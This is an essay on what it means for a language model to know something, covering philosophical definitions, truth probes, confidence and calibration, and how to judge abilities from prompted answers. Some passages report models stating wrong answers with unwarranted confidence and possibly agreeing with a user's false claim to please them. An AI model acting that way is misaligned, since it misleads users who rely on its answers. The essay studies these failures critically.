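When computer scientists say that a model knows the capital of Germany, they often mean only that it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that this establishes little, because the same model may still complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Few people would say that someone who gave both answers knew the capital.

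Requiring the right answer for every wording deals with the Hamburg case, but it doesn't test whether the model also gets right what follows from a fact. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Strictly speaking it can, because a footballer can live in one city and play for a team in another. But if the model also says that he lives in Barcelona and plays in the Spanish league, its answer about Inter Miami looks like a phrase it has picked up.

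### Five definitions and one platypus

Philosophers have argued since Plato about what knowledge requires besides being right. Fierro and colleagues take five definitions of knowledge from the philosophical literature and turn each into a condition a model would have to meet to know something.

| Knowledge is | A model knows a fact if it |
|---|---|
| True belief | gives the true answer with high confidence compared with the alternatives, accepts everything that follows from it, and accepts nothing that contradicts it |
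| Justified true belief | gives the true answer with high confidence and has a justification that people can inspect, such as sound reasoning or a source in its training data |
| A basic state with no parts | holds the fact in some store of known facts |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | reaches the true answer by a process that aims only at truth |
| Belief that works in practice | has a true belief that usually leads to other true beliefs on relevant matters |

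The first definition, from Crispin Sartwell, is stricter than it sounds because he thinks that no belief can stand alone. For example, nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, without having other beliefs about numbers. The third definition comes from Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus something else, and that believing is an attempt at knowing.

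Fierro and colleagues tested some of the definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model output that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore failed the test for true belief. It passed the test for justified true belief because, when prompted to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals, described platypuses as warm-blooded animals that have fur and produce milk, and noted the eggs as an exception. It also passed the practical test, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

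The other two definitions are harder to apply. If a model's store of known facts is everything it outputs, the model knows that platypuses are mammals, but it also knows every falsehood it outputs. If the store is a separate part of the network, nobody has found that part. Fierro and colleagues suggest applying the virtue definition by tracing an answer to its source in the training data and checking whether the model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones, but nobody has done this for the claim about platypuses.

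The model's failure on the first test seems undeserved. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalisation like "birds fly", and a zoologist might give the same answers. The definition is also too strict for anyone to meet, because a person who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet. The model's pass on the second test may also be undeserved, because an explanation that a model gives on request may be unrelated to why it gave the answer.

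Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular, with 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists agreeing with it. For justified true belief, the figures were 47 and 57 per cent. Most of both groups rejected Williamson's view, including 84 per cent of the philosophers. On true belief, 49 per cent of the philosophers disagreed and 52 per cent of the computer scientists agreed, although the questionnaire left out the requirement about consequences. The practical definition, which is the closest to how researchers test models, was rejected by 60 per cent of the philosophers.

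Among the philosophers, 54 per cent said that language models do not know anything now, and 11 per cent said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, at 31 per cent no and 34 per cent yes. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists). These were small groups of volunteers judging the models of 2024. Still, the philosophers' doubts were evidently about language models in particular, because only 22 per cent of them denied that anything non-human can know.

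### Lucky answers and one-way facts

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In a well-known example, John sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a dog, but a real sheep is hidden behind it. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he is right only by luck.

The same can happen to an agent. Suppose someone asks it who the mayor of a town is, and it consults the town's official website, which nobody has updated for a year. The website names Ana Ortiz. She lost office in the spring, but got it back last week when her successor resigned. The agent's answer is true and its source is reputable, but it doesn't know who the mayor is. A person who had read the same page wouldn't know either, so cases like this are no special reason to deny that machines can know things.

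Bare models are prone to a cruder kind of luck. A model might say that the capital of Peru is Lima because Lima is the Peruvian city people write about most. The same habit would lead it to name Sydney as the capital of Australia. Fierro and colleagues describe a way to filter out some guesses, which Biran and colleagues used in 2024. Researchers remove an essential part of the question and discard any fact that the model still gets right. If a model says "basketball" whether or not the question mentions Michael Jordan, its correct answer about Jordan doesn't count. The filter would miss the guess about Lima, though, because that guess depends on the country's name. To catch it, researchers would have to ask about countries like Australia or examine how the model arrived at its answer.

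Models can also recall a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Tom Cruise as her son. Both questions concern the same fact, so on the strict definition of true belief the model doesn't know it.

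A model that can recall a fact in only one direction still knows something. People learning German can often give the English for a German word but not the German for the English, and it would be odd to say that they know nothing until they can do both. Models can also draw the reverse conclusion when the original sentence is in the prompt, so the trouble seems to lie in retrieving the fact from the weights, not in seeing what it implies. It is more accurate to say that the model knows who Tom Cruise's mother is but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and that this kind of knowledge depends on the question.

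### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Some philosophers and psychologists divide knowledge into kinds instead of choosing one definition. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to give relevant and roughly true answers across a wide range of tasks. "Worldly knowledge", the ordinary human kind, requires using a world model, an internal structure that matches how things in the world are arranged and behave. For example, people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they can work out how the objects would move.

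GPT-4 answered the question about the ball and the box correctly ten times out of ten. When Yildirim and Paul replaced the words with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. They suggest that it had inferred that the task was to compare two possibilities, and had then judged which phrase sounded more plausible. That works for common phrases but becomes unreliable for rare ones. A system might also translate well by learning how the sentences of two languages correspond, while representing very little of what those sentences describe.

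Yildirim and Paul allow that a model can have some worldly knowledge, because the most efficient way to predict text may be to recover the processes that produced it. Othello-GPT did this by learning to represent the state of the board. They doubt that this result extends easily to ordinary language, because text may cover the world less densely than the training games covered Othello, and nobody can list the parts of the physical world and give each one its own token. They also note that the evidence from colour words is weaker than it sounds, since the correlation between the model's arrangement of colours and the human one was only about 0.2 in the study by Abdou and colleagues.

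One question put to a 2023 model proves little about 2026 models, but swapping common words for rarer synonyms is still a good test. The distinction fits some facts better than others. A person who knows that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 doesn't simulate anything. She read the date or heard it from a teacher, and could know it with only a vague idea of the battle. So for names and dates, the difference between a model's knowledge and a person's can't be that only the person uses a world model.

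### Whether knowledge needs belief

All of the five definitions except Williamson's include belief as an ingredient. If models have no beliefs, they fail the other four however good their answers are. The philosopher Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a person can know something without believing it. He imagined a man who learned the dates of English kings and queens at school but has forgotten doing so. When a friend quizzes him, he gets several dates right because of those lessons, though he thinks he is guessing. Some philosophers say that he knows the dates but doesn't believe his answers. Most think that knowledge requires belief, and say either that he doesn't know the dates or that he believes them without realising it.

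To find out what people believe, economists can offer them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that nobody can pay a language model, and that it isn't clear whether a model would care about money. They propose to look inside instead, for a representation that marks statements as true or false. To count as belief-like, it should meet four conditions, each of which is a matter of degree:

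- Accuracy: on subjects where the model ought to be right, the beliefs that researchers read from it are mostly true.
- Coherence: the beliefs are consistent, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: one method of reading the beliefs works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

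A probe's accuracy in telling true statements from false ones does not by itself show that it detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for this task in 2023, and the probes did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but the training set contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about chance, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that goes with truth in affirmative sentences, possibly whether the words belong together, since "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together with or without a "not".

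Coherence is not enough either. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, without telling the probe which statements were true. But many properties other than truth behave the same way, including being believed by most Westerners and, for the most part, being true in the Sherlock Holmes stories. The method also failed when Herrmann and Levinstein reworded the sentences.

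The first results on uniformity were discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations could differ between affirmative and negative statements about the same cities. Bürger and colleagues, who trained the truth classifier on Llama-3-8B, found a likely reason. The models they studied had one direction that separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, and another that reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences picks up a mixture of the two and fails on negated sentences. Separating the two directions removed much of the problem, at least for short and unambiguous statements.

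Use is the hardest condition to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that chooses an umbrella over a newspaper to take out in the rain. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper, the representation was guiding its choice. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler experiment, in which changing the representation affected whether a model labelled a statement true or false. But it is generally difficult to say what a model should do when one of its beliefs changes. That also depends on its goals, since a model could use true beliefs to lie as well as to be honest.

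The evidence for belief-like representations is therefore fairly good for simple facts, even in small models. It is much weaker for the questions where people most want to know what a model believes. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on settled facts, so they can't be sure that it still detects belief when the statement is about free will or next year's economy. Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that the uniformity requirement exists largely because it helps researchers. A model that kept track of truth differently for each subject would be hard to interpret, but it might still have beliefs.

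### Reading degrees of confidence

Belief comes in degrees, and people are surer of their own names than of tomorrow's weather. Researchers often say that a model is, for instance, 75 per cent confident of something. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers mean this literally, and that all three methods they use to measure a model's confidence are open to doubt. The paper uses the example of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

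The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask how confident it is. But sampling is random, so the model might have given a different figure. A second method is to ask the question many times and count the answers. The count depends on the temperature, which the user chooses. If the model gives "Fincher" a probability of 75 per cent and another director 25 per cent at a temperature of 1, these become 90 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 0.5. Keeling and Street think we can deal with this by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. They still see no established reason why the spread of answers should match a degree of belief.

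The third method reads the probabilities directly. Suppose the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" produces these probabilities for the next token: "Yes" 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12, and 0.08 for everything else. Taking "Yes" alone gives a confidence of 0.50. But "Sure" means the same thing, so perhaps the right figure is 0.60. Some of the rest is irrelevant, which suggests dividing by the total for all the words that mean yes or no:

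confidence = P(yes-words) / [P(yes-words) + P(no-words)] = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

This ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question. There is no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent chance of saying "Probably" with a 50 per cent chance of saying "Yes". All the figures may also change if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

Keeling and Street conclude that models may well have degrees of belief but that the evidence is inconclusive. Their objections are convincing against putting an exact figure on a model's confidence. They are weaker against the idea that a model is surer of some things than of others. People's reports of their own confidence also change with the wording of the question, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs.

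Agents also provide evidence that was scarce in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein judged that models did too little for anyone to infer beliefs from their behaviour. If an agent that can make only a limited number of searches looks up one fact before acting but relies on another without checking, it has treated the second as more certain. This evidence is not conclusive, because the agent may only have learned that people usually check certain kinds of fact.

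### Judging by behaviour

Interpretationists, who take Dennett's intentional stance as a guide to what a system really believes, don't think we need to find beliefs inside a model. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that models like ChatGPT literally have knowledge, beliefs and intentions. They object to starting from low-level details of how a model computes, a mistake they call the "Just an X" fallacy.

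Millière and Buckner set out the argument that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions. People are good at recognising when someone answers a question, and they say, quite literally, that ChatGPT answers questions. That gives them a reason to think that it does. Answering a question requires having beliefs about the subject and intending to reply, so whatever justifies saying that ChatGPT answers questions also justifies saying that it has beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of the argument. They respond to the objection that models lack justification for what they say by arguing that models either have it or don't need it.

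A sceptic will object to the first step, because people also say that a cash machine refused their card. Stone and Stojnić think that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them like humans. The reply must be the argument from usefulness, since a cash machine, like a thermostat, has a short mechanical description and a chatbot doesn't. The less coherent the chatbot's behaviour is, the weaker that argument becomes.

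Older models were sometimes incoherent. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) gave models observations that conflicted with established facts, such as a kidney that was not in the abdomen. People usually keep the established fact and doubt the observation. Flan-T5-XXL kept the fact 83 per cent of the time when asked to choose the best explanation, but only 7 per cent of the time when asked which of two statements to revise. The second version contained awkward negative sentences, which may explain part of the difference, but no single set of beliefs easily fits both results.

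Even coherent behaviour can fit more than one set of beliefs. If a chatbot agrees with a user that the moon landings were faked, it may believe so, or it may believe the opposite and be trying to please. Questions from a neutral user would help to separate these explanations, and so would a reliable truth probe. Interpretationists can accept the probe's evidence, because what happens inside a system affects what it would do in untested situations.

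Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, tries to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. He proposes that researchers look for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that play some of the roles of beliefs and desires but need not be exactly like human ones. Researchers would define new categories as they learned how models work, and might find states that guide output as beliefs do but lack sentence-like contents. This is a sensible way to do research, but it leaves open whether a model with such a state knows anything in the ordinary sense. That question may matter less once people know exactly what the state does.

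### Knowing what it knows

A person who knows a subject well usually knows the limits of that knowledge. Researchers often measure this in models by calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. However, calibration requires very little knowledge. On a quiz with equal numbers of true and false statements, someone who always says "50 per cent" is perfectly calibrated without knowing which statements are true. The useful ability is to give high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones.

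A model can have this ability without showing the user how confident it is. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that assigns 70 per cent confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", users will trust 15 wrong ones. DeVilling attributes this wording to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer complete and confident replies. He gives the example of a commercial model from October 2024 that stated the exact time in Tokyo and mentioned that it had no clock only when the user challenged it.

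*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI's researchers, offers a related explanation: most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train models to score well are training them to guess. Figures OpenAI published with the paper show how much the guessing can change. On a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. Of the questions they answered, the newer model got 46 per cent right and the older one 24 per cent, so the newer model could partly tell which questions were beyond it.

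*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. One pathway makes the model decline by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress that pathway. These features become active when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answers. They stay inactive for Michael Batkin, an invented name, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated these features artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. This suggests that false answers can arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has no relevant fact about the person.

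Some models also carry information about where their answers come from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built pairs of prompts from Wikipedia passages. In one kind, they deleted a name that the model had already shown it could supply, so it had to rely on memory. In the other, the passage contained a name that the model could not supply from memory, so it had to read the prompt. A probe on the model's activations told the two cases apart with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers that saw only the text scored at most about 0.68, so clues in the wording could explain some of the probe's success, but not all of it.

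A belief is better justified when it comes from a suitable source. A traveller asking an airline's chatbot about refunds wants an answer based on the airline's policy, not on what the model learned about airlines in general during training. Brink and colleagues found that errors rose by up to 70 per cent when models used the wrong source, though using the right one did not guarantee a true answer. Researchers can use their probe to check an answer's source, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model itself uses that information to assess how reliable its answer is.

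Knowing where one's knowledge ends is also different from understanding the word "know". In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models statements such as "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", then asked whether the speaker believed it. When the belief was false, the models correctly said yes only 54 per cent of the time. They also did not consistently apply the rule that nobody can know something false. A model might fail to reason about knowledge in these ways and still know many facts, just as small children know things long before they can explain the difference between knowing and believing.

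### Facts encoded but not stated

If a model's activations contain information missing from its answers, asking it questions will underestimate what it knows. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues measured this for three open models. For each question, they collected many right and wrong answers and counted how often a scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Some scores came from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gave an answer. Others came from a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations.

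The internal scores did better for all three models, by 40 per cent on average. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts. This differs from the more familiar problem of failing to find the right prompt, because the model could assess the answer but not generate it.

People have similar trouble when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Someone may be unable to recall an actress's name but recognise it immediately in a list, and most people would say that in a sense the person knew it all along. With a model, though, the probe picks out the right answer, not the model itself. The researchers trained the probe on examples of right and wrong answers, so it may combine pieces of information that the model never combines. If so, the fact is in the network only in the sense that it could be worked out from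 information there.

Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use would distinguish the two cases. If changing the information altered the model's output on a related question, the model would be using the fact even though it could not state it. If the change had no effect on any of the model's output, only the researcher with the probe would know the answer.

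## What a prompted answer can and cannot prove

Most people judge whether a language model knows a subject from its answers, without seeing its activations. In July 2020 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who had early access to GPT-3, gave other users a rule: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked, so he considered the failure his own.

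Gwern's rule resembles the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. A single crash shows that something is wrong, but a single right answer proves less because a model can be right by luck. The first half of the rule therefore needs checking as much as the second.

### Nonsense questions put to GPT-3

The best-known case behind the rule comes from Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). GPT-3 was a base model, so Lacker began each session with five sensible questions and their answers, from a prompt OpenAI recommended. The model then handled ordinary questions well, saying that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. But it also said that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3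 didn't quite know how to object to a nonsense question. He also warned that a different prompt might change this, since his examples included no nonsense questions.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied with such a prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 output "yo be real" for the question about bonks. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tried a longer version on new questions, and GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense ones. It rejected "How many kidneys does a pencil have?" but answered the same question about a cow.

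GPT-3 also rejected some sensible questions. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. When Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt, GPT-3 answered the hard drive question. But it still rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", which resembles the nonsense example about Hawaii. So GPT-3 had some ability that Lacker's prompt had not brought out, but part of that ability was sensitivity to wording.

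### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose someone samples 300 answers to one prompt and none is right. If each answer has a probability p of being right, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the success rate is probably below 1 per cent. This is an example of the rule of three, which sets the upper 95 per cent limit on the success rate at about 3/n after n trials without a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for drug trials that find no side effects, but tells readers to ask how thoroughly the doctors looked. With a language model, the limit holds only for the prompt and settings that produced the samples.

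In *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026), three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 300 stories and pieces of advice. None of these texts used a miracle or an unexplained coincidence to solve the problem. The paper's formula puts the upper limit for the rate of such solutions at 1.2 per cent. Shigemura alone judged the texts and counted doubtful cases as absent, so the true figure may not be exactly zero. But when Shigemura asked outright for examples, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 attempts. The absence of such solutions from the 300 texts therefore does not show that the models had no information about divine intervention.

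As a rule about proof, then, the second half of Gwern's rule is right. As a rule about evidence it is wrong, and a likelihood ratio shows why:

likelihood ratio = P(result | the model has the ability) / P(result | the model lacks it)

Multiplying the odds before a test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If a model with the ability is more likely to succeed than a model without it, it is also less likely to fail, because each model's probabilities of success and failure add up to 1. So if a success counts in favour of an ability, a failure on the same test must count against it to some degree.

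A failure with Lacker's prompt was very weak evidence that the model couldn't spot nonsense. All his examples had straight answers, so a model that could spot nonsense might still have continued the pattern, say, 95 per cent of the time, and a model that couldn't would have done so nearly always. The ratio of those two probabilities is about 0.95, so a failure hardly changes the odds that the model has the ability. If a prompt instead allows objections, a model with the ability might fail only 10 per cent of the time and one without it 90 per cent. The ratio is then 1/9, and a failure is good evidence that the ability is missing.

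People could learn especially little from a base model's failures. The blogger nost (2021) pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that pretraining rewards a model for predicting the mistakes a writer would make, not for showing what it can do. The essay recommends rewarding the model for doing the task, much as a tester might put food at the end of a mouse's maze, for example by training it further on examples of the task. If the model still fails, it is no longer plausible that it simply hadn't picked up what the tester wanted. A success is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the skill from the extra examples.

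Post-training has since made models much better at treating a plain question as a request for a correct answer, but it hasn't removed the problem. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time until mid-2025. Newer Claude models object to them more than 90 per cent of the time, GPT and Gemini models less often.

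A model that answers an impossible question may still carry the information that the question has no valid answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models questions about mathematics and code, some of which were impossible, such as the cotangent of −540°. A single direction in the activations separated the impossible questions from the others with an average score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the clearest cases, pushing the activations along that direction changed whether a model treated a question as invalid 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a random push did. The information could therefore affect the answer, but often it did not.

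Other failures can't be explained by the choice of prompt alone. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound did little to identify the flawed ones. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84. The models' activations separated the two kinds of question better than their answers did, but only moderately well.

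### When a failed search becomes evidence

A long search that fails to find an ability is evidence against it if a model with that ability would probably have shown it. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point: a report of no burglaries from 99 per cent of a city's residents is much better evidence that there were none than the same report from 10 per cent. Nobody can try every possible prompt, but some searches are more thorough than others. Fifty samples from each of twenty very different prompts usually reveal more than a thousand from one. For example, Gekhman and colleagues found right answers that a probe could detect but that never appeared in 1,000 samples. Those answers probably had less than a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in any one sample, but that estimate applies only to the prompt used.

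Testers can also check the search by trying it on an ability they know the model has. If the search misses that ability, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the model lacks them.

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its prompt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) argues that published scores mix the model's ability with the effects of its harness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with large token budgets and repeated attempts, but calls its results a conservative lower bound because a better harness or search strategy might raise them.

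It is reasonable to call a score a lower bound, but someone who responds to every failure with "the right prompt would have worked" is making a claim that no failure can refute. The claim is also trivial if any prompt is allowed, because a prompt can contain the answer, and then any model that can copy text would know everything. It becomes useful once it excludes such prompts and limits the effort allowed. An example is "Someone who doesn't know the answer could get it from this model within an hour." If several people try for an hour and fail, that is good evidence against it. The unlimited claim is at most a reason to keep looking, which may be enough for a tester who is worried about a dangerous ability.

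### Lucky and hand-picked answers

A right answer can be a guess. A program that chooses at random among four options has a 94 per cent chance, or 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, of being right at least once in ten tries, so anyone who posts only the successful try has not shown that the program knew the answer. If the question asks for a year out of a thousand possibilities, ten random guesses succeed only 1 per cent of the time, so a right answer is much stronger evidence that it did.

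A weak ability can look strong for a similar reason. If a model answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time, 500 samples have a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including the right answer at least once. They will also include about 495 wrong answers. Whoever picks out the right one supplies part of the knowledge, which can be measured in bits, like the loss in pretraining. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1 in 100 to certainty takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

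The model may still have supplied most of the information in the answer. If a program typed letters at random instead, the person would have to supply about 94 bits to get a particular 20-letter answer, rather than 6.6. But much of that reduction comes only from producing English of roughly the right kind, and the last 6.6 bits separate knowing the answer from having a list of candidates.

When a model produces 500 answers and one is right, what that proves depends on who or what picks it out. If a proof checker selects the one valid proof, the credit belongs to the model and the checker, because no person supplied any mathematical insight by choosing. If the model compares its own answers and picks the right one, the system knows more than any single answer suggested. A historian who recognises the right date among the 500 already knew it.

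Publishing only selected answers also distorts impressions of a model's quality. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave 14 models standard creativity tests, including one that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. On that test, only 0.28 per cent of the answers reached the level of the top 10 per cent of people. If every answer had that chance, a batch of 500 would include at least one such answer about three times in four. The same model, given the same prompt, could produce anything from below-average ideas to original ones, so a single published answer, whether dull or brilliant, is weak evidence of the model's ability. The effect of prompt wording also varied between models, so a ranking based on one wording may not hold for another.

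### Hints in the prompt

When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated the horse Clever Hans in 1907, he found that its trainer was giving it cues without realizing it. People who write prompts can also give cues unknowingly. Someone who rewords a question after each wrong answer and stops at the right one has used knowledge of the answer to decide when to stop, and may have put some of it into the wording. After enough rewording, nost argues, the test is testing the human and the machine together.

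The "yo be real" prompt raised this worry in 2022. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had published nonsense questions in The Economist that GPT-3 answered seriously. A post called *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* replied that GPT-3 could often tell such questions from sensible ones if the prompt invited it to. One reader objected that the invitation made the task much easier, because perhaps one question in 10,000 is ordinarily nonsense, but the invitation might raise a model's estimate to about one in three.

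Suppose the model must be 80 per cent sure before it objects, which means odds of 4 to 1. If the starting probability is one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. If the starting probability is one in 10,000, it needs a ratio of about 40,000. Two words that seldom occur together might provide the smaller ratio, but the larger would require a much better grasp of the subject.

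The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) tested whether GPT-3 was relying on such superficial cues by keeping the hint and changing the questions. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, so he asked about things that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. He also let it answer "I don't know", which it did when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis published every question he asked with this prompt, and judged that GPT-3 told the categories apart better than chance but not reliably. His sample was very small, but his design was better than that of either side in the original argument.

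The comparison with Clever Hans is only partly apt, because the trainer's cues changed with each sum, while the "yo be real" instruction was the same for every question. The instruction therefore gave GPT-3 no information about which questions were nonsense. It was more like telling pupils that an exam contains some trick questions, which makes the exam easier but leaves them to find the tricks. A hint that varies with the right answer is much worse, because a model could succeed by following the hint alone.

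Psychologists later guarded against such hints when they tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 objects. The owner waited with Rico in a separate room, and the experimenter chose at random which objects to ask for. Rico fetched 37 out of 40 correctly. The equivalent for a language model is to have someone who doesn't know the answers write the prompt. Removing the prompt would exclude hints, but would make it harder to say what the output is evidence of.

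### Why new variants are better evidence

Likelihood ratios also explain why a familiar question makes a poor test. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers her a swap. She should swap, because that wins the car two times out of three. Many web pages explain this, so a model can give the right answer from memory. If the contestant wants a goat instead, she should keep her door, which hides a goat two times out of three, and a model that has only memorised "swap" will get this wrong.

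Suppose a model that can work out the odds is right 90 per cent of the time on both versions, while one that relies on memory is right 90 per cent of the time on the original and 15 per cent on the variant:

| Question | Right if it works out the odds | Right if it relies on memory | Likelihood ratio of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant wants the car | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Contestant wants a goat | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 |

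If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a right answer to the original leaves them equally likely, while a right answer to the variant raises the first to 6/7, or 86 per cent. A wrong answer to the variant counts against the ability, with a ratio of 0.10/0.85, or about 1/8.5. Three right answers to three variants would give a ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, but only if a model without the ability is no more likely to pass one variant after passing another. A model with a shortcut for "the contestant wants the opposite" could pass all three.

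Variants also become less useful as tests once models may have seen them, as happened with the transparent bag task. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to the models within a year. It helps to choose a model whose knowledge cutoff is earlier than the question, provided that nothing later has leaked into its training data.

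### Rules for a fair test

These problems suggest five rules for anyone who wants to find out what a model knows:

- **Fresh items.** Write new questions, including some for which the answer a model is likely to remember is wrong.
- **Fixed prompts.** Choose several wordings, the settings and the number of attempts in advance. Use separate practice questions to improve the prompts.
- **Complete reporting.** Publish every output, with the exact model, the settings and the method of choosing any examples.
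- **Matched controls.** Give the same hints with questions that call for the opposite response.
- **Equal treatment.** When comparing a model with people, give both the same instructions, practice and number of attempts.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) shows what controls add. It gave a small model that runs on users' own devices 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model declined or corrected only 30.9 per cent of them. That result alone doesn't show that the model could detect any false premises, since a model that refused questions at random would also get some of them right. But it refused only one of the 150 answerable questions used as controls (0.7 per cent), so its refusals were far from random.

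Few published studies report enough for readers to apply these rules. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4 per cent gave the date of the test, and of those on reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent reported whether reasoning was switched on. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, which can turn one model's failure with one set of settings into a claim about what AI cannot do. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such tests.

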